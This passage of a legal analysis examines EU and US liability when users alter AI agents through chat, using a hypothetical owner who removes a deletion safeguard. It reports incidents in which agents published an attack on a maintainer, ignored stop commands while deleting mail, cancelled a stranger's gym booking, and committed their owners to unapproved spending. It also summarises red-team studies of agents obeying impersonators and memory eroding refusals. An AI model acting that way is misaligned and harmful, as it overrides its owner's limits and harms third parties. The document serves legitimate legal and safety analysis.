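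1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Removing Maria's confirmation check clearly increases the risk. It also arguably changes the agent's performance, since the program used to wait for her approval and now acts without it. Whether the change is substantial also depends on what the manufacturer foresaw, which is harder to settle. If the company had studied what happens when owners switch confirmations off, the change would not be substantial, and the company would have to defend a design that allowed it. In *Robinson* it made no difference that the maker could foresee the alteration, but here foresight tends to keep responsibility with the maker. That gives companies an unfortunate reason to write thin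 risk assessments, although a company that overlooked an obvious use of its product would have trouble defending the design.

Product safety law may determine whether a change is substantial before the directive's own test applies. Recital 39 refers to the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, under which changes that consumers make for their own use, or have made on their behalf, are not substantial. An edit that a coding model makes at Maria's request fits that description well. How far the regulation covers standalone software is debatable, but where it does, her change is not substantial, however dangerous it was.

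Even a substantial modification would not make Maria a manufacturer, because the directive defines both "making available on the market" and "putting into service" as acts in the course of a commercial activity, and she ran the agent at home. A separate definition of "manufacturer" includes someone who develops a product for personal use, which might cover her, but Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and both again require commercial activity. Under Recital 40, a product modified through software counts as newly available from the moment of the change. This sets the date of availability, and it would be a stretch to read it as making a private act commercial.

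Maria is not liable as a manufacturer, and the commercial maker of an agent can argue that its program was sound on release and that the missing check is a later defect. If that argument succeeds, neither is strictly liable to her brother. The legislators seem to have had businesses in mind, since recital 39 discusses refurbishing, repair and remanufacturing. Leaving private individuals who modify products to ordinary fault law was sensible for someone rebuilding a lawnmower in the garage, but it is harder to defend when the maker supplies a tool that lets any customer rebuild the product with a sentence.

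Article 8(5) lets states use existing or new sectoral schemes to compensate victims when nobody is liable. States don't have to do so, and a scheme covering deleted family photographs seems unlikely.

### Whether an invitation is consent

There is no gap if the maker consented to the change. Article 4(5) covers third-party modifications, "including substantial modifications", that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A project that tells owners to rewrite its program and gives them a command for doing so has consented in the ordinary sense of the word.

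The maker would answer with recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component "merely by providing for the technical possibility", by recommending certain brands or by failing to prohibit others. It would argue that editable code is only a technical possibility, and that an open licence does little more than leave changes unprohibited.

This argument is reasonable for a bare licence but weak for a customisation feature. The recital deals with connecting components and services, whereas Article 4(5) lists modification separately. Even if the same principle applies to both, the word "merely" means it may not cover a maker that has done more, as NanoClaw's has with its /customize command.

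The brother would still have to show that the maker's consent covered removing safety checks. Inviting users to change a wake word does not obviously permit them to remove the check on deletions. A maker could set limits in advance, as comma.ai does for altered versions of openpilot. But if the maker's own chat feature removed safety checks on request, a clause refusing consent to their removal would look like a disguised disclaimer of liability, which Article 15 prohibits. A limit would be more convincing if the software enforced it.

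The law is probably best read to mean that a maker consents to the changes its tool is built to make and to the kinds of change it recommends, but not to everything its licence permits. Judges could reasonably find consent in more cases or fewer, and national courts may disagree until the Court of Justice of the European Union rules.

Recital 18 also applies to the coding model. If the owner chooses the model herself, the agent's maker does not consent to the connection merely by recommending a brand. If the maker presents the model as part of the product, the model is within the maker's control even though another company supplies it. NanoClaw, which uses Claude by default, is closer to the second case. NanoCo and Anthropic could then both be liable for a defect in Claude that made the agent defective. A component maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the product's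 design or the product manufacturer's instructions, but Maria's instructions do not count because she is not the manufacturer.

### Defects that were there from the start

Consent alone does not win the brother's case, because he still has to show a defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that the public at large, rather than one user, is entitled to expect. An agent that stops asking because its owner told it to is not obviously defective. People expect a setting to work as described, and many would be annoyed by an agent that ignored them.

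He would do better to challenge the original design, as he could under *Soler* in New Jersey. A maker cannot argue that a defect arose later if, from the start, the program could erase files permanently or let one chat message remove the only safeguard against doing so.

Article 7 helps him because courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Recital 32 goes further and states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. An agent that gains or loses functions through conversation acquires new features in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether its behaviour was unexpected, because Maria expected it to work without prompts but did not expect it to erase her brother's only archive while clearing space. The recital also does not remove the need to prove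 a defect, because Article 7 lists new features as only one of nine circumstances for a court to weigh.

Foreseeable use includes some misuse. Recital 31 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive gives the example of people losing concentration while operating machinery. An owner who tires of an agent's prompts and tells it to stop sending them is at least as predictable. The recital adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning in the installation guide would protect a European maker even less than it would protect one in New York.

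The brother still bears the burden of proof, but the directive eases it. If he presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The most useful records may be on Maria's computer, however, and the directive leaves disclosure by people outside the lawsuit to national law.

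Once the brother proves that a defect contributed to the loss, Maria's part in it does not reduce what the maker owes him, because Article 13 rules out reductions for the acts of third parties. In the earlier example of a $10,000 loss, the maker would owe him the full sum and could then try to recover Maria's share from her under national law. If Maria sued over her own lost files, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

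Under the Bundesregierung's bill, when a thing is damaged, the fault of the person who had it in their keeping counts as the owner's fault. If the agent had ruined a laptop that the brother had lent to Maria, her carelessness would therefore reduce his claim. The bill lists data separately from things, so on its wording the rule does not cover his photographs.

### Maria's three variants

In the volunteers variant, the directive does not cover the maintainers or Maria. It does cover the company that made the coding model, because the company sells the model commercially. That company may be the only defendant subject to strict liability, although it had the least to do with the agent's design. The brother would have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect a coding model to ask before it removes a check on deletions, or at least to explain what else the check protects. Maria's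 clear request is a strong argument against that claim, as it was under American law.

The claimant may also have to pursue a company outside Europe. When a manufacturer has no base in the EU, Article 8 lets the claimant also sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the claimant can sue a company that provides services such as storing and dispatching the goods. This works for physical goods stored in a warehouse, but a program downloaded from an American website may have no such intermediary.

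The hosted variant is the easiest for him. The company runs and updates the agent and supplies the chat window, and its own system made the edit. The company therefore has control on either reading of Article 4(5) and cannot argue that the defect arose after release. He still has to prove a defect. His main evidence would be that the system deleted a safety check at one customer's request, even though the check protected other people's files.

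In the sharing variant, the stranger has no strict liability claim against Maria if she posts her version as a hobby. The volunteers remain exempt too. If she instead sells copies for €3 through a small business, and her change is substantial, she becomes the manufacturer of the modified agent and is liable without fault, even though she cannot read the program. A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part she did not affect, but the defect here is the missing check, which is what Maria changed. Selling the copies also starts a new ten-year period for bringing claims.

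### What fault law leaves to the victim

The directive does not affect claims based on something other than a defective product. In Germany, as the Bundesregierung explains, strict product liability applies alongside the fault-based rules in sections 823 and following of the Civil Code. The brother can therefore sue Maria for negligence even though she is not a manufacturer. A court would ask whether a careful private user would have told an agent to stop asking when it had access to somebody else's only copies.

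Section 823 protects property and similar rights. German courts have treated the deletion of files as damage to the drive that held them, so the brother has a much stronger claim if he owns the drive than if Maria does. To recover his purely financial loss, the neighbour would generally have to show an intentional wrong or the breach of a law meant to protect him. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code covers any damage caused by fault, including financial loss, so the neighbour has a much stronger case in France than in Germany.

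In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier for victims by letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. Against private users, the presumption would have applied mainly if they had "materially interfered" with the conditions in which the system operated, which describes Maria's conduct fairly well. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later formally withdrew it. Victims must therefore prove causation under their own country's existing rules, unless they can use the new product liability law.

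### Which countries have the new rules

Four days before the deadline, many member states were not ready. Reed Smith's summer survey found three that had finished, and *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists the same three. Germany joined them in October, when its parliament passed the new law on the 8th and the law was published on the 27th. Austria's justice ministry published a draft the same month, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). The table combines the summer survey with these later steps.

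| Latest known position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Bill before parliament in November 2026 | Sweden |
| Ministry draft in autumn 2026 | Austria |
| Draft legislation by August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| First steps by August 2026, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
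| No known public progress by August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

If a member state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, victims cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, and existing national law continues to apply. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive where its wording allows, and the state may owe compensation for the delay, but neither helps much with a small claim over lost files.

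National statutes will also differ on some points. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for when proof is excessively difficult, which could help claimants against the makers of agents. Finland also does not let manufacturers argue that science could not yet have revealed the defect, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. A maker might try to use it when an agent does something nobody could have predicted, but the risk that an agent will delete the wrong files is already well known.

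### The AI Act and users who change agents

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state. Regulators enforce its duties, mostly through fines, and it gives Maria's brother no general right to compensation. The Act can still help him indirectly, because the liability directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

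The Act divides responsibility between a provider, who develops an AI system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so Maria has no deployer's duties at home. The AI LEAD Act, an American bill, includes private users in its definition of a deployer.

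An agent can involve two sets of duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model is an AI system, while the model has separate rules. Deleting a confirmation check from the agent changes the system but not the model.

Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes an AI system can become its provider only if they substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that handles family messages and files normally is not. If Maria ran a small business and told her agent to read applications and reject the weak candidates, this could make her the provider of a high-risk system, with duties such as risk management and record-keeping. The original company would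 usually no longer count as the provider, but it would have to cooperate with her unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. Maria's edit involved no training, and even an enthusiast who retrained a downloadable model at home would fall far short. The threshold is a sensible way to find companies that are in effect building new models, but it does not measure danger, because deleting a few lines of code takes almost no computing but can make an agent much riskier.

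Both the AI Act and the liability directive treat substantial modification as a distinct event, which suits a refurbished machine better than an agent. Nannini and colleagues point out that agents accumulate memories and adjust to feedback while they run, which makes it hard to distinguish anticipated adaptation from substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

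That argument is about providers of high-risk systems, but the same difficulty arises with household agents and under the liability directive. Over a year, an owner might tell her agent to answer the plumber without asking, to tidy the shared drive on Fridays and to stop bothering her at work. Perhaps none of these requests is a substantial modification by itself, and neither law has a rule on whether a court should add them together. Maria's case is simpler because a single edit removed the check, and comparing the code before and after would show it.

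## Agents changed by chat in 2026: what went wrong and who made the change

It matters under American and European law who altered a product and whether its maker invited the change. Those facts can be hard to establish with agents, as the incidents since OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 show.

Many changes made by conversation do no harm. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the writer forwarded some voice memos to an agent for transcription, and it downloaded and installed the software it needed, then transcribed them. The writer had asked for a result, and the agent chose the method, which left new software on the computer. In the harmful cases, too, a person wanted a result and the agent chose the method, although in several of them nobody had changed the agent beforehand.

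### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which had its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub, offered the project a small speed improvement. Shambaugh rejected it under a policy that requires human contributors, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors." The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

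Shambaugh did not know whose agent it was. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog, he reconstructed the account's activity. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests that software was running it rather than a person. He asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs, and he asked its owner for the history of SOUL.md, the instruction file that sets an agent's character.

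The owner then came forward anonymously. A later post by Shambaugh, available in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the owner's account of what they called a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog about its work. They supervised it very little, in messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. Afterwards they told the agent only to "act more professional" and kept it running for six more days.

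"You respond, dont ask me" is very close to what Maria typed. However, her request removed a check that the software enforced, and nothing in the owner's account indicates that this agent ever had such a check. It is also unclear from the account whether the agent saved the instruction to a file. If it did not, the instruction was a one-time order, not a change to the agent.

SOUL.md was certainly modified, but only some of its lines have a clear author. The file begins "You're not a chatbot" and ends with a line describing the file as the agent's own, "yours to evolve". Both phrases come from OpenClaw's standard template, which the technology news site The Decoder quotes. After the opening, the template describes the agent as becoming someone, but Rathbun's version has "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" instead. The misspellings "Your" and, in a line about free speech,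 "ammendment" suggest a human author. Shambaugh thought that many other lines read like a model's writing.

The owner could not say when two of the more combative lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had entered the file, but mentioned that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for agents, and had absorbed material there. That explanation is plausible for "Don't stand down" but less convincing for the free-speech line, which misspells "amendment". Language models seldom make that mistake, though an agent can copy one that its owner typed elsewhere. The file also included an instruction to inform the user of any change to it. Shambaugh counted this as evidence against unnoticed drift, but a model can ignore such an instruction.

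Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, a 20 percent chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it without an agent. If the agent did act without instruction, he suspected that the owner had supplied several lines of SOUL.md and the agent had edited and added others. These are a careful victim's estimates, based on circumstantial evidence such as writing style and the speed of posting. The owner could have invented SOUL.md. The owner's statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests this is probably a slip for "did not", but a lawyer in a defamation case would ask about it.

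Who wrote SOUL.md may matter less to the owner's own liability than it seems. The owner let a program publish posts about named people without reading them, and left it running after learning what it had done. A court could call that careless whoever wrote the combative lines. Who wrote the file matters more for the maintainers, because they invite the agent, in their template, to rewrite its own character. If the agent added the dangerous lines itself, the harm can be traced to that invitation without any user having asked for the change.

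All of this assumes that somebody can find the owner. This owner ran the agent on a sealed-off virtual machine with its own accounts, to protect their personal data, and switched between models from several companies so that no company saw everything the agent did. Separate accounts are a sensible security precaution, but they also hid the owner from Shambaugh, whom the agent had harmed. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub and the model companies to disclose account details. That takes money and time, and a court may refuse if the claim looks weak.

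Ars Technica, a news site, later published a story about the affair that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to Shambaugh. It withdrew the story, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh pointed out on The Shamblog that readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations, but nobody could trace the agent. He called for rules on operator liability and a way to tie each agent to its owner.

### Agents that acted in their owners' names

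In the other well-known incidents, the agents used their owners' accounts, so it was clear who owned each agent. It is harder to tell what the owners had done to cause the harm.

Chris Boyd, an engineer, had mainly given his agent more access before it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that he first used it for a daily news digest and then connected it to iMessage. He changed the code only after it sent the messages, to add his own security patches. A rule that blamed owners for every change to their agents would therefore blame him for this repair.

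Steinberger responded that he intended OpenClaw for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks, and he blamed most security breaches on users who do not read its guidelines. Boyd writes software for a living, so he belonged to that audience. But Steinberger had also described receiving code changes from people who had never programmed. A court deciding whether the maintainers could foresee users like Maria would probably give that account more weight than his description of the intended user.

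Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation to fit what the model can take in at once, which is called compaction, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it ignored them, and she had to run to her computer to end it (Willison, 2026).

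Yue's safeguard was a sentence in a conversation, and the agent software removed it automatically. She had not modified the agent herself, so the maintainers' design is an obvious target for criticism. But the only reported loss was her own, so the licence's disclaimer would be an obstacle if she sought compensation from them.

The clearest harm to an outsider happened at an Australian gym. Andrew, who works in the AI industry, used an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to book his classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it reserve places months beyond the normal limit. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and tested this by removing the person in first position, which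 moved Andrew up to third. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that he asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the event to 30 April 2026 and gives the owner's full name, but records no change to the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, stressed in a notice that the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal (ASD (2026)). Nor did the request imply approval, because asking to move up a queue implies that other people will end up further back, not that anyone will lose their place altogether. The booking company is a possible defendant too, because its system accepted the cancellation. Schneier (2026) warned in *AI Genie in the Wild* that AI systems will find and exploit any vulnerability there is. That warning will make it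 harder for such companies to call this kind of misuse unforeseeable.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a New York Times report of a case in which the owner did pay. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

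| Case | What the owner had asked for | Earlier lasting change to the agent | Who suffered | Owner publicly named? | Recorded payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Fix bugs, blog, and reply without asking | An altered SOUL.md, some of it by an unknown author | Shambaugh | No | None |
| Boyd | A news digest; he then connected iMessage | New access; his code changes came later | Boyd, his wife and random contacts | Yes | None |
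| Yue | Suggest deletions and wait for approval | None | Yue | Yes | None |
| Gym | A higher place on a waitlist | None on record | A stranger on the waitlist | Yes | None |
| Davos | A speaking slot or meetings | None on record | Heyneman | Yes | Nearly 4,000 euros, by Heyneman |

None of these five cases is a clear example of a user asking for a change in chat and the changed agent then harming someone. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a victim who sees deleted files or a false message has no reason to suspect an earlier edit to the agent, and the owner may not know about the edit either.

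### Twenty researchers and six agents

The press tends to report dramatic failures. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately provoked failures and recorded the results. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents set up at Northeastern University's Bau Lab. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Each could run commands and rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own instructions.

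The study describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five further tests in which the agents largely resisted manipulation. It does not estimate how often agents fail, because one example is enough to prove a weakness exists.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and has administrative control over it, from non-owners, who only talk to it. The agents they tested often failed to tell the two apart. They carried out most of what non-owners asked, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole message that contained it. In a different test, two agents kept a pointless conversation going for at least nine days at the owner's expense.

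In two of the failures, a stranger made a lasting change to someone else's agent. A researcher who posed as the owner got an agent to delete its memory and instruction files and to reassign administrative access. Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of written rules that he could keep editing. His later edits led it to remove people from the Discord server, and it shared the rules with another agent without being asked. So if Maria's brother found a reckless line in her agent's instruction file, he could not assume that she had asked for it.

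A third case shows how a confirmation check can fail. A non-owner emailed an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole email account. It asked for confirmation more than once, but it asked the non-owner instead of the owner. It then wiped the owner's local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

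Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for this. They list the non-owner, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software who allowed unlimited commands, and the company that trained the model. Without choosing among them, they conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs." This is too pessimistic about their own example, because the paper lists unrestricted command access among the lab's own choices for the project. OpenClaw's defaults are permissive, but a court would begin with the people who had removed the remaining limits and given outsiders a way to reach the agent. The conclusion is much more convincing for the agent with the editable rules, where the harmful text belonged to one person, the agent belonged to another, and the people the agent removed had no connection to either.

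The study also found that the agents rarely pursued long plans without detailed human instructions and often got stuck during their own set-up. When talking to an agent did not solve a set-up problem, the researchers gave the job to a separate coding agent such as Claude Code, which usually did better. So in early 2026, a drastic change to an agent's program was more likely to involve a person and a separate coding agent than an agent rewriting itself unprompted.

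### Agents that become less safe as they remember

An agent can also change without anyone asking, through the notes it keeps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a controlled study from September of that year, tested whether saving experience makes agents less safe. One test used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its earlier work, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The researchers asked it for harmful code before it had any saved strategies, and again with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. They also tested several models with another memory system, which supplied records of past successes and failures. The models behaved unsafely in some runs with the memory and in none without it.

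Nobody attacked these agents or retrained their models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated tests of this kind on more models, examined tools that agents build and reuse, and described one likely mechanism. An agent saves the interactions that earned good feedback and later looks up the ones most similar to its current task. If people praised it for getting things done, most of its examples will show it doing that, and few will show it refusing or asking.

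The tests involved coding agents and deliberately harmful requests, so the figures do not carry over to a household assistant, but the mechanism could still operate there. If Maria thanked her agent every time it acted without bothering her, its notes might gradually favour acting without asking. A confirmation check in the source code would survive this, but a rule in an instruction file might not. Comparing the program before and after would show no difference, and no single message would count as a request for the change. A victim's most promising option would then be to challenge the maintainer's decision about what the agent should remember.

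### Who counts as the author of a change

When a user does ask for a change, the coding model chooses how to make it, and the wording of the request determines how much is left to the model. Maria might name the dangerous change: "Delete the check that makes you ask before you erase files." She might only imply it, as in the original case: "Stop asking before you act." Or she might write, "You're slow in the evenings, please speed up," and the model might find that the agent spends its evenings waiting for her approval and remove the check to save time. No lay person could foresee that. Suppose the agent later erases her brother's photographs in all three versions.

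The simplest description is that Maria made the change and the model was her tool, like a word processor used to write a libellous letter. This gives the brother a defendant he can find. It is right for the request that names the check, because the model had little left to decide and Maria knew that files could now disappear without a prompt. It is only partly right for "stop asking", because she chose to have no interruptions but the model decided to include permanent deletions. It is wrong for "speed up", because a careful person in her position would not have expected the result, though she could still be at fault if she carried on after the model reported what it had removed.

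If the user is not the whole author of a change, the company that trained the model can look like a co-designer, because its training influences which edits the model makes and how fully the model explains them. Owners may not notice that influence. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when a researcher raised politically sensitive subjects, though the owner had not asked for any such limit. The company looks most like a co-designer when the user says "speed up", because the model, but not the user, had processed the code that showed what the check did. The description also fits "stop asking" fairly well, since the model could have kept the check for deletions or asked which prompts annoyed her. When she names the check, the model has followed a clear order, and the most one could expect from it is a warning.

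The company would object that it knows nothing about Maria's household and cannot have designed millions of private edits. That is a fair reason not to call it the author of this edit, but a weaker defence to a product claim, where a court would ask how the model generally handles safety checks.

The maintainer is better described as someone who invited the change. An invitation shows that a maker could foresee a kind of change, but not who decided on a particular one. If the documentation explains how to switch off confirmations, the maintainer invited a request to switch them off by name, and probably "stop asking" too, but not the removal of a check for the sake of speed. However, if a complaint about speed can lead to the loss of a safety check, the program has a design problem, and the maintainer would be responsible for that even though it never wanted the edit.

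Yao proposes a fourth description, in which the user and the AI system act together and a court examines each step separately. He distinguishes using AI as a pure tool, with step-by-step human control, from joint planning, in which one side sets the goal and the other chooses the means. A third category, autonomous drift, covers an agent that pursues something the user never asked for. To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions of the log:

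1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by being irreversible or affecting other people, without confirmation?

Under these questions, Maria's "stop asking" is joint planning, because she set the goal and the model chose the means. "Speed up" is too, because removing the check does save time and the log would show the connection. Yao's categories therefore group an edit she half expected with one she could not have imagined, although she knowingly approved more of the first. Yao compares joint planning to hiring an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for methods the client did not control. On that view, Maria bears little responsibility for "speed up" and more for "stop asking". If she names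 the check, she has also chosen the means, and the comparison no longer helps her. Yao accepts that users who knowingly hand over control may share the blame.

The comparison with contractors is imperfect because a model cannot pay damages. When a homeowner is not liable for a builder's carelessness, the victim can sue the builder. Yao instead moves liability to the developer or deployer that gave the system its abilities. That may be good policy, but contractor law does not require it. Yao also leaves open which developer he means, and in the volunteers variant the coding model and the agent software come from different suppliers. He is mainly concerned with agents that take a harmful action during a task. Maria's case involves an edit and a deletion a week later, and the answers to his questions may differ for each.

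Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that human and AI contributions become so entangled that nobody can reliably separate them, and that courts should stop trying. When harm occurs, they would replace the inquiry into what caused it with strict liability for businesses or no-fault compensation schemes. Their argument is persuasive for MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md, which the owner and the agent may both have edited over several weeks. It is less persuasive for a single change made in conversation, because the user's message and the model's edit are separate texts, and a court that has both can see fairly well what the user asked for and what the model added.

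Yao's approach of examining each step is the most useful for a single recorded edit, provided that the court also asks what the user could have foreseen. Maria is mostly responsible for the request that names the check. She shares responsibility for "stop asking" with the model's maker. The maker is more responsible than she is for "speed up", and the maintainer may also be responsible if the program made the check too easy to lose. The gym case falls between the last two, since Andrew could expect to overtake other people but hardly to remove one of them.

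### Records that would settle a dispute

Most of these distinctions disappear if nobody kept the conversation. A court would want:

- the user's exact words and the messages before them;
- whatever the model told her before the edit, and her answer;
- the altered files as they were before and after;
- the name and version of the model that made the edit, and of the one that later did the damage;
- any skill, instruction file or documentation that the model had read for the task;
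- the commands the agent ran when the harm occurred.

In Maria's case, liability would probably depend mostly on the conversation before the edit. If the model had written "this also covers permanent deletion" and she had replied "fine", her lawyer would struggle to argue that the scope of the change surprised her. If the model had been following an instruction in a skill to remove every prompt, the skill's author would be a more important defendant than the model's maker.

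Records of changes to an agent can be misleading. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many owners had left their OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, where an outsider could pose as the owner and insert messages into conversations. A request under Maria's name may therefore not be hers. An agent's own explanation is even less reliable. In one comment, the agent MJ Rathbun wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Maria's brother also should not treat the coding model's one-line report as proof of what it changed.

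Existing software keeps only some of these records. OpenClaw's settings history has gaps, and NanoClaw has no approval trail for memory edits. An agent with broad access to the computer may also be able to alter the records of what it did. Yao would therefore require tamper-evident logs and let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging. In the hosted variant, the company controls the logging, and it has the staff to keep proper records but also a motive to discard damaging ones. In the volunteers variant, the logs are on Maria's own computer, and she may have deleted them without knowing what they were.

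## American courts, bills and regulators on AI agents, 2025 to 2026

The United States has no counterpart to the new European directive. State law and a few preliminary rulings mostly determine whether an AI program counts as a product and who is responsible once a user has changed it. Several bills are before Congress, and one deals expressly with users who alter an AI system.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies: an app as a product

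The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which a language model plays fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal trial judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

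Conway treated the app as a product for complaints about how the company had built it, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters write, but Conway said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage.

This distinction helps Maria's brother, whose best complaint is about the program's design. The neighbour's loss comes from a false sentence about a plumber, which a maker could argue is expression, so the neighbour would do better to complain that the program sent the message without anyone's approval.

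Conway also let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. Garcia alleged that Google had substantially helped build its model into the app. By that reasoning, a model maker that helps design an agent is more exposed to liability than one whose model the agent's owner connects without its help, so the brother would want to know how closely the model maker and the maintainer had worked together.

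Character.AI also lets users create characters by describing them in ordinary language, a mild version of what Maria did. A trial might have examined who is responsible for a character that a user wrote badly. But in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

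The question was still open that summer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complained that courts are unsure whether to treat AI models as products. The group has a reason to stress the uncertainty because it is promoting its own bill, but the legal experts in Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, were hardly more confident. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays for the damage a rogue agent does or how careful its developer must be.

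ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits and he had not believed the story. Maria's coding model gave her no comparable warning about what the check protected. A warning to her would not have reached the neighbour anyway, since he saw only a message cancelling his plumber.

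### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exception for private individuals, and Maria both used her agent and had it modified.

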